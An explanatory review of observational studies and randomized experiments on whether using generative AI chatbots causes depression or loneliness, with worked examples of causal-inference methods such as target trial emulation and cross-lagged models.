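In *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025) divide the method into two steps. First, researchers write a protocol for the target trial, the randomized trial that would answer their question. Then they imitate that trial as closely as they can using observational data, meaning records of what people did outside an experiment.

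Writing a protocol makes researchers specify details that observational studies often leave vague. *Best (but oft forgotten) practices*, a guide for nutrition researchers, lists several, such as who could take part, what each group would do, when they would start and whether they could later change what they were doing. The middle column below describes what an ideal trial of frequent AI use might look like, and the right column shows what the team's surveys could supply.

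| | Ideal randomized trial | Emulation with survey data |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Adults who don't yet use AI often | Adults on survey panels, including people who already use AI often |
| What is compared | Using AI several times a week or more, or using it less | The same, going by people's own answers |
| How people enter a group | By lottery | By their own habits |
| When follow-up starts | On the day of the lottery | At the first survey |
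| Outcome | PHQ-9 score some months later | PHQ-9 score in a later survey |

Assigning chatbot use by lottery would make the two groups alike, apart from luck, in loneliness, health and everything else. Survey respondents choose their own habits, so researchers have to adjust for the differences statistically. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, a study of heart patients, describes this lack of random assignment as the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation, and concludes that researchers need detailed data on confounders at the start.

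One common calculation gives more weight to people whose AI use is unusual for someone like them. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. A quarter of the lonely people use AI often, compared with an eighth of the others. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the chance that someone equally lonely would be in the same group, either frequent users or everyone else.

| | Frequent users | Everyone else |
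|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 50 people, weight 4 | 150 people, weight 1.33 |
| Not lonely | 100 people, weight 8 | 700 people, weight 1.14 |
| Weighted total | 200 lonely, 800 not | 200 lonely, 800 not |

Suppose that lonely people average 10 on the PHQ-9 at the later survey and other people average 5, regardless of how much they use AI. Before weighting, frequent users average 6.7 and everyone else averages 5.9, so AI use appears to raise scores by 0.8 points. After weighting, both groups average 6.0.

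Surveying people twice also establishes the order of events, since a PHQ-9 score from October can't have caused the AI use that someone reported in July. But low mood in July could still have caused both the AI use in July and the low mood in October. To remove reverse causation, researchers need to compare groups that start with similar moods.

The method has corrected some serious mistakes. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who had taken statins, a type of cholesterol drug, for more than four years had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than people who took none. The study grouped people by how long they ended up taking the drug, which favors those who stayed well enough to continue. Other researchers later compared people who were just starting statins with people who weren't and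 found no effect on cancer, in line with randomized trials.

But an emulation can balance only what researchers have measured, and it doesn't correct inaccurate answers. In *Time to rename target trials, 'observational studies'*, Prasad lists treatments that looked good in emulated trials and then failed in randomized ones. In one emulated trial, for example, people hospitalized with severe flu were far less likely to die if they took Tamiflu, but a randomized study found no benefit. The list includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong.

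### What the team did and found

Perlis and colleagues used three waves of a national online survey, run between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025. At the start, 19,099 adults reported how often they used generative AI, and 2,862 of them (15.0%) used it several times a week or more. The comparison group was everyone who used it less often or not at all, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. Only 3,109 participants (16.3%) returned for a later survey. If both groups returned at the same rate, about 470 of those who returned were frequent users.

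In the main analysis, frequent users' PHQ-9 scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's (a difference of −0.18, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). Frequent users therefore did slightly better, but the difference is tiny, about 0.03 SD. If AI use had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three (p = 0.65). The interval extends from a benefit of almost a point to a harm of just over half a point.

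The researchers repeated the analysis with other definitions of the outcome and again found no significant effect, so the result doesn't depend on one way of scoring depression. These checks don't address problems with who returned for another survey or how the researchers defined frequent use.

The result is much stronger evidence against a large harm than against a small one. Taking the confidence interval at face value, an estimate of −0.18 is about 170 times as likely if AI use has no effect as if it raises scores by 1.08 points, the January coefficient for daily use. The estimate is only about four times as likely under no effect as under a harm of 0.5 points, and twice as likely as under a harm of 0.3 points. The emulated trial couldn't reliably detect a harm as small as the ones that the experiment by Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook and Instagram, which were equivalent to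 0.3 to 0.4 points.

### Comparison with the January survey

The emulated trial was published four months after the January 2026 survey, but its data are older. The team finished collecting them in early January 2025, more than three months before the survey began. The trial is therefore not a follow-up of the people in the survey, and the two studies compare different groups.

| | January survey | Emulated trial |
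|---|---|---|
| Data collected | April and May 2025 | June 2024 to January 2025 |
| Frequent use | Every day, or several times a day | Several times a week or more |
| Compared with | People who never used AI | Everyone who used AI less often |
| What the number measures | Difference in PHQ-9 scores at one time | Difference in how PHQ-9 scores changed |
| Result for every day | 1.08 (0.55 to 1.62) | Not separate |
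| Result for several times a day | 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) | Not separate |
| Result for several times a week or more | Not separate | −0.18 (−0.94 to 0.59) |

The emulated trial's interval ends at 0.59, below both January coefficients, but it overlaps slightly with the January intervals, which start at 0.55 and 0.35. Two estimates can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap this little. The gap between 1.08 and −0.18 is 1.26 points, and the gap for use several times a day is 1.04 points. If the two samples are independent, the intervals for these gaps are roughly 0.33 to 2.19 and 0.12 to 1.96. Both exclude zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

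The different definitions could explain much of it, however. In the January survey, 3,984 people used AI several times a week or more, but 1,832 of them used it less than daily. Suppose those 1,832, and everyone who used AI less than that, had no more symptoms than people who never used it. The average link for the whole group of 3,984 would then be

(1,053 × 1.08 + 1,099 × 0.86 + 1,832 × 0) / 3,984 = 0.52 points

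This is inside the emulated trial's interval. But if people who used AI several times a week but not daily had as many extra symptoms as daily users, the average would be 0.97 points, which is outside the interval. So the two studies may conflict sharply or hardly at all, depending on how many extra symptoms that group had.

The abstract gives only the later result. Comparing the returning participants at both surveys would be more informative, and this is possible because the 19,099 participants reported their AI use at the start. If frequent users were already a point more depressed at the start and the gap stayed the same, the January link probably existed in 2024 too, and continued AI use did not widen the gap. If there was no gap at the start, the link may have appeared only later, as more people took up AI or the products changed.

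### How the study could have missed harm

The emulated trial is least reliable for people who already used AI often. If daily ChatGPT use starting in spring 2023 raised someone's PHQ-9 score from 4 to 6 that summer, and the score was still 6 in June 2024 and again in the autumn, the study would record no change. Balancing the groups on their first PHQ-9 scores would not help, because it would match this person with someone who scored 6 for another reason.

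Some people who felt worse because of AI may also have stopped using it before the first survey. Epidemiologists call this the depletion of susceptibles, and Hansford and colleagues give a well-known example. An early observational study found less heart disease among women taking hormone therapy than among women who weren't. A later randomized trial found that starting the therapy increased the risk. When researchers reanalyzed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who weren't, they found a similar increase. The first analysis had mixed new users with women who had already taken hormones for some time without falling ill.

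The usual remedy is to include only people who have not used the treatment recently. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* describes a proposed study of binge drinking and the brain that applies a similar rule, excluding adolescents who already drink at a lower level. A similar study of AI would follow people who had never used it and compare those who started using it with those who didn't. The abstract of the emulated trial mentions no such restriction and classifies people by how often they already used AI.

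The study therefore mainly tests whether continued frequent use worsens mood over the next few months. This is still a useful test of the harm explanation, because frequent users' scores should have kept rising if loneliness and companion chatbot use reinforced each other in many users, or if dependence deepened with use. But the reinforcement between loneliness and chatbot use might take years, and all three survey waves fell within 204 days.

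Another problem is that five in six participants did not return. That alone doesn't bias the result, because people leave survey panels for many reasons unrelated to mood. Hansford and colleagues explain that bias arises if the treatment affects who returns and something else influences both returning and the outcome. Their example compares people who had one knee replaced with people who had both replaced in separate operations, and includes only patients who answered a questionnaire a year after surgery. If persistent pain made people less likely to answer and less able to move, and the two groups answered at different rates, the comparison could be wrong.

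The same could happen with AI. Suppose frequent use raised the PHQ-9 scores of one user in ten by 10 points and left the rest unchanged, for an average increase of 1 point. If only 5% of the affected users returned, compared with 16.3% of the others, the average increase among those who returned would be 0.33 points. Researchers can weight the returning participants to resemble the full 19,099 at the start, but weighting can't correct for a decline that began afterward in people who never came back.

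People also change their habits between surveys. Suppose 70% of the frequent users kept using AI often and 10% of the comparison group started using it often. The groups would differ in frequent use by only 60 percentage points at the later survey. If only current use mattered, a harm of 1 point would appear as 0.6 points, at the edge of the study's confidence interval. These percentages are invented, but AI use was clearly spreading, and 19.1% of the January survey's respondents used it several times a week or more. Random errors in people's reports of their AI use would shrink the apparent effect further.

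How much confounding remains depends on the weights. In the abstract, Perlis and colleagues describe the main analysis as weighted but don't list the traits that the weights balanced. If the first PHQ-9 score wasn't among them, the recovery of people who turned to AI when they were unusually depressed could hide harm from using it. For example, frequent users might have first scored one point higher than other people, and 0.3 of that difference might have faded anyway. If AI use then raised their scores by 0.12 points, they would still improve by 0.18 points relative to other people, as in the study.

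A good event could hide harm too. Someone who starts a new job may begin using AI at work and feel happier because of the job. Unmeasured confounding can also make AI look worse than it is, so none of this shows that the study missed harm.

### Differences between people

To check whether the average effect hid differences between people, Perlis and colleagues used generalized causal forests, a machine-learning method. It builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits participants by traits such as age or income to find groups in which AI use seems to have different effects. Averaging the trees gives an estimated effect for each kind of person. The researchers then tested whether these estimates varied more than expected by chance and found no significant evidence that they did (p = 0.81).

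If AI use caused the January survey's age pattern, one might expect some trace of it in the emulated trial. But so few frequent users returned that the researchers could detect only large differences. If a tenth of participants were especially vulnerable, the study would have included about 47 frequent users from that group. Even if the researchers had known in advance who was vulnerable, their estimate for the group would have had a margin of error of roughly ±2.4 points, about three times the margin for the whole sample, so a harm of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

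A causal forest also can't separate people by traits that nobody measured. The analysis could have detected a difference in harm between using AI for companionship and using it for spreadsheets only if the questionnaire had asked about those uses. Perlis and colleagues set out to study AI use at work, at school and in private life, and the main result covers all three together. There was some hint in the January survey that harm might be limited to personal use, and combining the three could make such a harm look smaller.

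HMP Global Learning Network says clinicians might still want to evaluate more closely people with existing psychiatric conditions, social isolation or problematic technology use. That caution is reasonable, but the emulated trial did not show more harm in any of these groups.

### What the result means for the other explanations

Perlis and colleagues write that the result "does not support the premise" that AI use causes more depressive symptoms, which is fair. They also tell clinicians that AI use is unlikely to do so in most US adults. That may well be true, but a study with so many existing users and so few returning participants can't establish it. In a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, they write that they can't rule out large effects in a very small group, but expect population-wide effects to be "modest on average". The headline "No Link" is misleading because the study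 tested whether AI use was followed by more symptoms, and users and non-users can differ in mood without either group getting worse.

In the same passage, the team suggests that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding". This is plausible because a lasting trait such as poor health could keep frequent AI users slightly more depressed than other people without widening the gap. But reverse causation or a reporting artefact could produce the same result. Someone who has been mildly depressed for years might use ChatGPT every night because of their depression and have the same PHQ-9 score at both surveys. Someone who exaggerates both their AI use and their symptoms would probably do so in both surveys.

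In the equations for two-way influence, the emulated trial estimates only *a*, the effect of AI use on symptoms, over a few months. Its null result is not evidence that depression leads to AI use, because *b*, the effect of symptoms on AI use, could be positive, zero or negative whatever the value of *a*. To estimate *b*, researchers would have to take people who used AI equally often at the first survey, balance them on other traits, and see whether those with higher PHQ-9 scores used it more by the next survey. The three waves might have allowed such an analysis, but the abstract does not report one.

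## Other studies that followed users over time

Researchers outside Perlis's team have estimated effects in both directions, though mostly for loneliness or general well-being rather than depression. They usually use cross-lagged models, which predict people's later answers from their earlier ones.

### How a cross-lagged model works

Suppose the same people report their AI use (*x*) and their symptoms (*y*) in two surveys, marked 1 and 2. The model has two equations:

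*y*₂ = *p*·*y*₁ + *a*·*x*₁ + *e*

*x*₂ = *q*·*x*₁ + *b*·*y*₁ + *f*

The coefficients *p* and *q* measure how far symptoms and AI use carry over from one survey to the next, while *e* and *f* cover everything else that changes them between surveys. In the first equation, *a* is positive if, among people who start with the same PHQ-9 score, heavier AI users tend to have higher scores later, as the harm explanation predicts. In the second, *b* is positive if, among people who start with the same AI use, those who are more depressed tend to use AI more later, as reverse causation predicts.

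Two surveys give ten quantities (the variances of four variables and the covariances between them) instead of the three from a single survey. This model has ten unknowns, so the data determine *a* and *b* if the model is right.

Adjusting for people's starting scores often isn't enough, because people differ in lasting ways. Two people might both score 8 on the PHQ-9 in the first survey. One talks to a chatbot every night and usually scores 10, but has just had a good two weeks. The other never uses chatbots and usually scores 6, but has just had a bad two weeks. By the second survey, they are back to their usual scores of 10 and 6. Because they started with the same score, the chatbot seems to have made its user more depressed, although neither person's usual level of depression has changed.

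This can produce false effects in both directions. Suppose lasting differences between people make up half the variation in AI use and half the variation in symptoms, temporary ups and downs make up the rest, and the lasting parts have a correlation of 0.4. Neither affects the other. AI use and symptoms would then have a correlation of 0.2, both within a survey and between surveys, and symptoms in the two surveys would have a correlation of 0.5. On standardized scales, the first equation would give

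*a* = (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.10

By symmetry, *b* would also be 0.10. A researcher might conclude that chatbots and depression feed each other.

A version called the random-intercept cross-lagged model compares each person with their own average. It splits every answer into the person's usual level and the deviation from it, and applies the two equations only to the deviations. In the example above, the chatbot user started two points below their usual score and the other person started two points above theirs, and both then returned to their usual scores. Neither change was related to using a chatbot more or less than usual, so *a* would be zero. The method needs at least three surveys, because two can't separate someone's usual level from a temporary deviation.

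Even this version can't rule out a temporary shared cause, such as a job loss. Like the emulated trial, it can also miss harm that was complete before the first survey, because that harm is already part of the person's average.

### Loneliness and social use in four countries

The best test of both directions so far is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), in which psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four.

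Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, such as having regular conversations or asking for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported any such use. All participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over that period, and a broader set of questions about their social connection.

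| | Did it predict more social chatbot use later? | Did social chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Lower social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by describing social connection as part of a fairly stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a year of chatbot use to reshape. That is reasonable, since there is little change to predict when a measure barely moves. But Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, and a result that appears on only one of two measures especially needs repeating.

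Both effects on isolation are small, and Folk told 404 Media that they are similar in size. He warned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other things could be changing in people's lives. In the simple cross-lagged model, lasting differences between people can produce two small effects of similar size. But Folk refers to "changes in chatbot use", which suggests that the analysis compared people with themselves.

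A temporary shared cause is harder to exclude. Folk and Dunn asked about several major life events, including moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. Social connection tended to be weaker after a breakup, but social chatbot use was not higher after any of the events. That makes these events an unlikely explanation, but it does little to rule out slower changes, such as a friendship cooling or an illness getting worse.

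### A year with Character.AI

Some of the Stanford researchers who ran the earlier Character.AI survey also followed users of the service over time. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 US users and reached 439 of them again after an average of about 12 months.

The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how readily they shared personal matters with them. They measured well-being by averaging responses to six statements on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

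Unlike the cross-lagged model, their main model predicts well-being at the second survey from use at the second survey, as well as from well-being and use at the first. Earlier use can therefore be linked to later well-being either directly or indirectly, through later use. The direct link is what remains when later use is held fixed. The size of the indirect link is the coefficient for how strongly earlier use predicts later use, multiplied by the coefficient for how strongly later use is associated with later well-being.

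| | Earlier use to later use | Later use and later well-being | Indirect link | Direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Companionship (from users' own descriptions) | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

All the coefficients are in standard deviations. None of the direct links was statistically significant. All three indirect links were, though the one for self-disclosure was only narrowly so (p = 0.048). The indirect link for companionship was not significant when the researchers used people's stated main purpose instead of their own descriptions.

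Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, but the indirect link is much weaker evidence about direction than it appears. The first part, that heavy chatbot users tend to still be heavy users a year later, is hardly in dispute. The evidence of harm depends on the second part, the link between later use and low well-being. Although the study lasted a year, both of these were measured in the same questionnaire, so it has the same problem as the January survey. Someone whose marriage broke down in the tenth month might report low well-being and heavy chatbot use in the twelfth, and in the model this would count as an effect of the chatbot on well-being.

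The study improves on a one-time survey. Its model controls for earlier use and well-being, so a negative coefficient means that people whose use was higher than expected at the end of the study also tended to have lower well-being than expected. The coefficient doesn't show whether use or well-being changed first.

To check whether the timing of the measurements mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys by mixing each person's first and last answers in different proportions. The link between use and later well-being was negative in every mixture, which they count as a sign of robustness, but it weakened as more weight went to the first survey. Reverse causation would produce this pattern, because falling well-being during the year would raise use at the end and not at the beginning, but so would harm that depends mostly on recent use.

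The researchers could have used these data to test reverse causation directly, by checking whether people with lower well-being at the start used the chatbots more a year later. However, their equation for later use leaves out earlier well-being.

The study's summary also says that less time with other people in person "mainly explained" the links between use and lower well-being, but the coefficients don't support this. Adding in-person time to the model reduced the coefficient for intensity only from −0.08 to −0.06, about a quarter. The smaller coefficient was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show that in-person time explained most of the link. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using chatbots led people to spend less time with others or people who had lost company turned to chatbots.

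Most of the people who dropped out had stopped using Prolific, the platform used to recruit them, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The models partly correct for this. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the other 331, the indirect link for intensity was larger, at −0.06.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

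In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied public Reddit posts instead of asking people how they felt. The posts were by users of Replika, a companion app that had about 30 million users by 2024. The researchers identified active users by phrases such as "my Replika". For each person, they compared the year before their first post or comment in a Replika community with the year after.

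To estimate how people's posts would have changed without Replika, the researchers used three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They used a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of being in the Replika group, based on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. They compared people with similar chances, which left 1,984 Replika users. Finally, they subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences.

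Text classifiers, trained on forums for people who are lonely or depressed, flagged posts with similar language. The share of posts with signs of depression rose by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The difference was 0.4 to 0.6 points for loneliness and 0.6 to 1.4 points for suicidal thoughts. Replika users' posts also began to focus more on other people and relationships, which the researchers see as a possible benefit.

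Yuan and colleagues write that their study cannot establish true causality, because something else in people's lives may have changed at the same time. Aalto University's press release, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, nonetheless calls the study one of the first "causal, long-term examinations" of AI companions.

Their own interviews suggest that this often happens. The 18 users of AI companions they spoke to had often started during a period of loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. One had lost his partner and chose a celebrity character who reminded him of her.

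If people start using a companion chatbot just after their mood falls, comparing the year before with the year after can make the chatbot look harmful when it isn't. Suppose 2% of someone's posts normally sound lonely. A breakup raises this to 8%, and two months later the person joins a Replika community. The share stays at 8% for six more months and then returns to 2%, as it would have without Replika. The year after joining still looks lonelier than the year before, because it includes six months at 8% instead of two.

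- Year before: (10 × 2% + 2 × 8%) / 12 = 3%
- Year after: (6 × 8% + 6 × 2%) / 12 = 5%

Replika appears to have raised the share by two points, more than any of the study's estimates for loneliness. The comparison groups correct for breakups only if their members went through them at the same point. Yuan and colleagues report that the groups followed parallel trends beforehand, which makes a slow decline over the earlier year less likely, but a sudden drop in the last few weeks of that year could still go unnoticed.

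Matching can also distort the results. The study's measure of change in lonely posts was almost flat for Replika users (0.03), but it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in all three comparison groups. So the apparent increase in loneliness comes mostly from the comparison groups becoming less lonely. Replika might have stopped its users from recovering in the same way. But the comparison group members were chosen because they resembled future Replika users, and some of them may have been going through an unusually lonely year. They would then have returned to normal while people with more lasting loneliness did not, as in the example of the two people who both scored 8 on the PHQ-9.

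Some people may also have used Replika happily for months before their first post, and gone to Reddit only when something went wrong. In early 2023, for instance, near the start of the study period, the company abruptly removed the app's erotic role-play, which distressed many users. And joining a forum about AI companions gives people a new place to discuss loneliness and relationships, so they may write about both more often without feeling any different.

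### Support from chatbots among Chinese students

In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 students at four vocational colleges in China three times, about eight weeks apart, and found links in opposite directions. The survey asked how supported students felt by AI chatbots, not how often they used them.

Students who felt more supported in the second survey were less lonely in the third (coefficient −0.17), but feeling supported in the first survey was not significantly linked to loneliness in the second. Feeling supported predicted more social anxiety from each survey to the next (0.16 both times), which in turn predicted more loneliness. The link with lower loneliness was clear among students with plenty of support from friends and family but absent among those with little.

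These results add little to the evidence on the direction of causation. Hu acknowledges the weakness of the simple cross-lagged model, but the random-intercept version did not produce a stable solution. Hu also raises the possibility that socially anxious students find chatbots more comforting than other students do, but the main results include no estimate of whether anxiety led to more perceived support.

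Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The average PHQ-9 score was almost identical in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the share of students scoring 10 or more rose from 55.0% to 72.9%.

### From loneliness to depression

Of the four studies, only Hu's used the PHQ-9, and it adjusted for depressive symptoms rather than treating them as the outcome. Folk and Dunn measured isolation and connection. Three of the six statements in the Character.AI study are about company or support from others, so a person's score could fall without any change in mood. The Reddit study did look for depression, but in the language of people's posts, which is not equivalent to a clinical score.

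Loneliness and depression often go together, but a small effect on one implies an even smaller effect on the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that each standard deviation (SD) of social chatbot use raised isolation by 0.05 SD, and each SD of isolation raised depressive symptoms by 0.5 SD. Each SD of chatbot use would then raise depressive symptoms by 0.025 SD, or about 0.2 points on the PHQ-9. The emulated trial could not have detected a difference that small, so chatbots could be making some people slightly lonelier without contradicting its result.

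Another difference is that these studies followed people who talked to chatbots for company, advice or support, while the January survey counted every use of AI. One would most expect harm from companionship, so a harmful effect among Replika users would be weak evidence of harm to someone who uses ChatGPT to draft emails.

The same caution applies to reverse causation. Folk and Dunn's results support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots for company, but the link in the January survey is between depression and how often people use AI for any purpose. If a lonely accountant who already uses ChatGPT every day at work starts asking it for advice about her sister, her social use increases, but she would still be a daily user in the January survey.

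## Experiments that give people chatbots or take them away

The January survey, the emulated trial and the studies that followed users over time all observed people who had chosen how much to use AI. A randomized experiment assigns AI use by chance, so neither low mood nor any shared cause, even an unmeasured one, can influence the assignment.

### What the lottery does

The equations for two-way influence show why this works. Let *z* be 1 for people whom the lottery assigns to use AI more and 0 for everyone else, and let *c* be how strongly the assignment changes their use:

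*y* = *a*·*x* + *u*

*x* = *b*·*y* + *v* + *c*·*z*

Apart from chance differences, the other influences on mood (*u*) and on AI use (*v*) have the same average in both groups, even if they are related to each other. The groups' AI use therefore differs by *c* / (1 − *a*·*b*) and their symptoms by *a*·*c* / (1 − *a*·*b*). Dividing the difference in symptoms by the difference in AI use gives *a*, the effect of AI use on symptoms.

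In the earlier example, AI use relieved symptoms (*a* = −0.10, *b* = 0.20), but a one-time survey gave a slope of 0.096, which made chatbots look harmful. In an experiment with *c* set to 1, AI use would be 0.98 higher in one group than in the other, and symptoms would be 0.098 lower. Dividing the difference in symptoms by the difference in use gives −0.10, the true effect.

This works only if the assignment affects mood solely through AI use. Paying one group more, or leading it to expect an improvement, could affect mood regardless of AI use. The groups also stay comparable only if similar people drop out of each.

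Experiments that give people chatbots and experiments that take them away test different things. Suppose someone has lost a few friends because of two years of chatbot use. Two weeks without the chatbot won't bring the friends back, so a withdrawal experiment could find no effect even though the chatbot had done harm. Losing a useful tool in the middle of a project is also annoying, which could hide an improvement in mood. Giving a chatbot to someone who has never used one avoids both problems, but the experiment has to last long enough for harm to develop. Researchers who hand out chatbots also usually tell people how to use them, such as by discussing their feelings every day, which few users do unprompted.

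### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran their withdrawal experiment between May and July 2026 with 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The team randomly assigned 306 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to go without for one day. They had the control group abstain for a day partly to make participants less inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

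A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on phones and other computers. Someone who used a different assistant on their phone would have gone undetected unless they admitted it.

| | Outcome | Difference between groups (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the two weeks | Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| | Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
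| | Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| | Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Two weeks later | Loneliness | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| | Emotional state | 0.08 | 0.294 |
| | Broader well-being | 0.07 | 0.320 |

Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly during the two weeks either. People who gave up AI worked about as many hours as the control group, so their extra social contact did not take time away from work.

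When the researchers asked them how their social lives had changed, 41.5% described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned the most direct form of displacement, turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others described more free time or being more present in conversations.

The emotional state result matters most for the question of depression. Zhao and colleagues took this measure from an earlier Facebook experiment by Allcott's group. Like the index in the later study by Allcott and colleagues, it probably partly covers depression, but Zhao and colleagues did not include the PHQ-9 among their outcomes.

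The p-value for emotional state at the follow-up implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.22 SD. If higher scores mean better mood, as in the Facebook study, this range includes both no effect and an improvement of 0.16 SD, the size of the January link for daily use. The estimate for the two weeks should be more precise because it uses four surveys per person instead of one. The two-week estimate for loneliness has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.045 SD. If the one for emotional state is similarly precise, the researchers would probably have detected an immediate improvement of 0.16 SD. Their result is therefore evidence against a quick recovery of that size, but not against a slower or smaller one.

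### Dropout, payment and expectations

Of the people assigned to two weeks without AI, 14% did not complete the survey at the end, compared with 26% of the control group. The payments probably explain the gap, since people who complied earned a bonus of $80 in the group without AI and $5.71 in the control group.

Unequal dropout can bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups. If as many controls had stayed as in the other group, the additional people would have made up 13.6% of the controls who finished. If their loneliness had fallen by 0.5 SD more than that of the controls who did stay, average loneliness among controls would have been 0.07 SD lower, and the effect of giving up AI would have shrunk from 0.10 to 0.03 SD. If the missing controls had instead become lonelier, the true effect would be larger than the published one. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave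 more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, which makes a serious distortion less likely. But this weighting can't correct for changes in loneliness that the earlier surveys didn't detect.

Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92% of controls. The main analysis compares everyone by assigned group, whether or not they complied. This preserves the random assignment but slightly understates the effect of stopping. If those who did not fully comply got no benefit, the reduction in loneliness among those who did would be about 0.12 standard deviations.

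Participants necessarily knew whether they had been asked to give up AI. Someone who has agreed to two weeks without it may make a point of seeing friends, or may expect to feel more connected and answer accordingly. The follow-up gives some reason to worry about this. Two weeks after the experiment, people from the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than controls did (a difference of 0.43 SD), but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The records are noisy and incomplete, so a real reduction is possible, but expectations may have influenced the reports. The difference in loneliness was also larger after people had gone back to AI than while they were doing without it, which is odd unless they had formed lasting social habits.

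Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics were relationships and personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests ordinary use well but only weakly tests the personal use linked to symptoms in the January survey. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people most attached to it.

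Time spent on AI each day made no difference to how much people benefited from stopping, although under a simple version of the harm explanation, the heaviest users would benefit most. People who had started using ChatGPT earlier had larger reductions in loneliness. That could mean that AI displaces more human contact as it becomes part of someone's routine, but start dates weren't randomly assigned, so early adopters may differ in other ways.

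### Assigning daily conversations

The largest experiment that added AI use suggests that personal conversations with AI are harmful. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the total as 12,365 people. Those who talked to a chatbot became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone.

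This is the most direct experimental evidence for the harm explanation. The researchers measured depression, included a comparison group that carried on as usual, and published their hypotheses and methods in advance. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the published plan, gives reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking to an AI system might help people sort out their worries or keep them dwelling on them. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out.

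The evidence has limits too. According to the plan, the depression measure was a single question about how depressed people had felt the day before, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, so the harm they found could be quite small. The control group had no daily task, so the harm might have come from writing about one's problems every day rather than from using a chatbot.

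*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of conversation topic separately from that of the daily task. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to discuss emotional and personal matters or debate government policy. They separately randomized how warm the chatbot was, which they controlled by adjusting the model's internal calculations.

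Participants answered questions about depression, anxiety, well-being and loneliness before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined most of the answers on the first three into a score for emotional health. Warm chatbots, which behaved as if they wanted a relationship, had no effect on this score compared with cold ones (0.00 SD, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 SD lower at the end than those who discussed policy (−0.11 to −0.01).

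That small difference may mean that emotional conversations were less beneficial than policy debates, rather than harmful. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, people who had emotional conversations for a month were no worse off (0.01 SD), while those who debated policy were slightly better off (0.09 SD). This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

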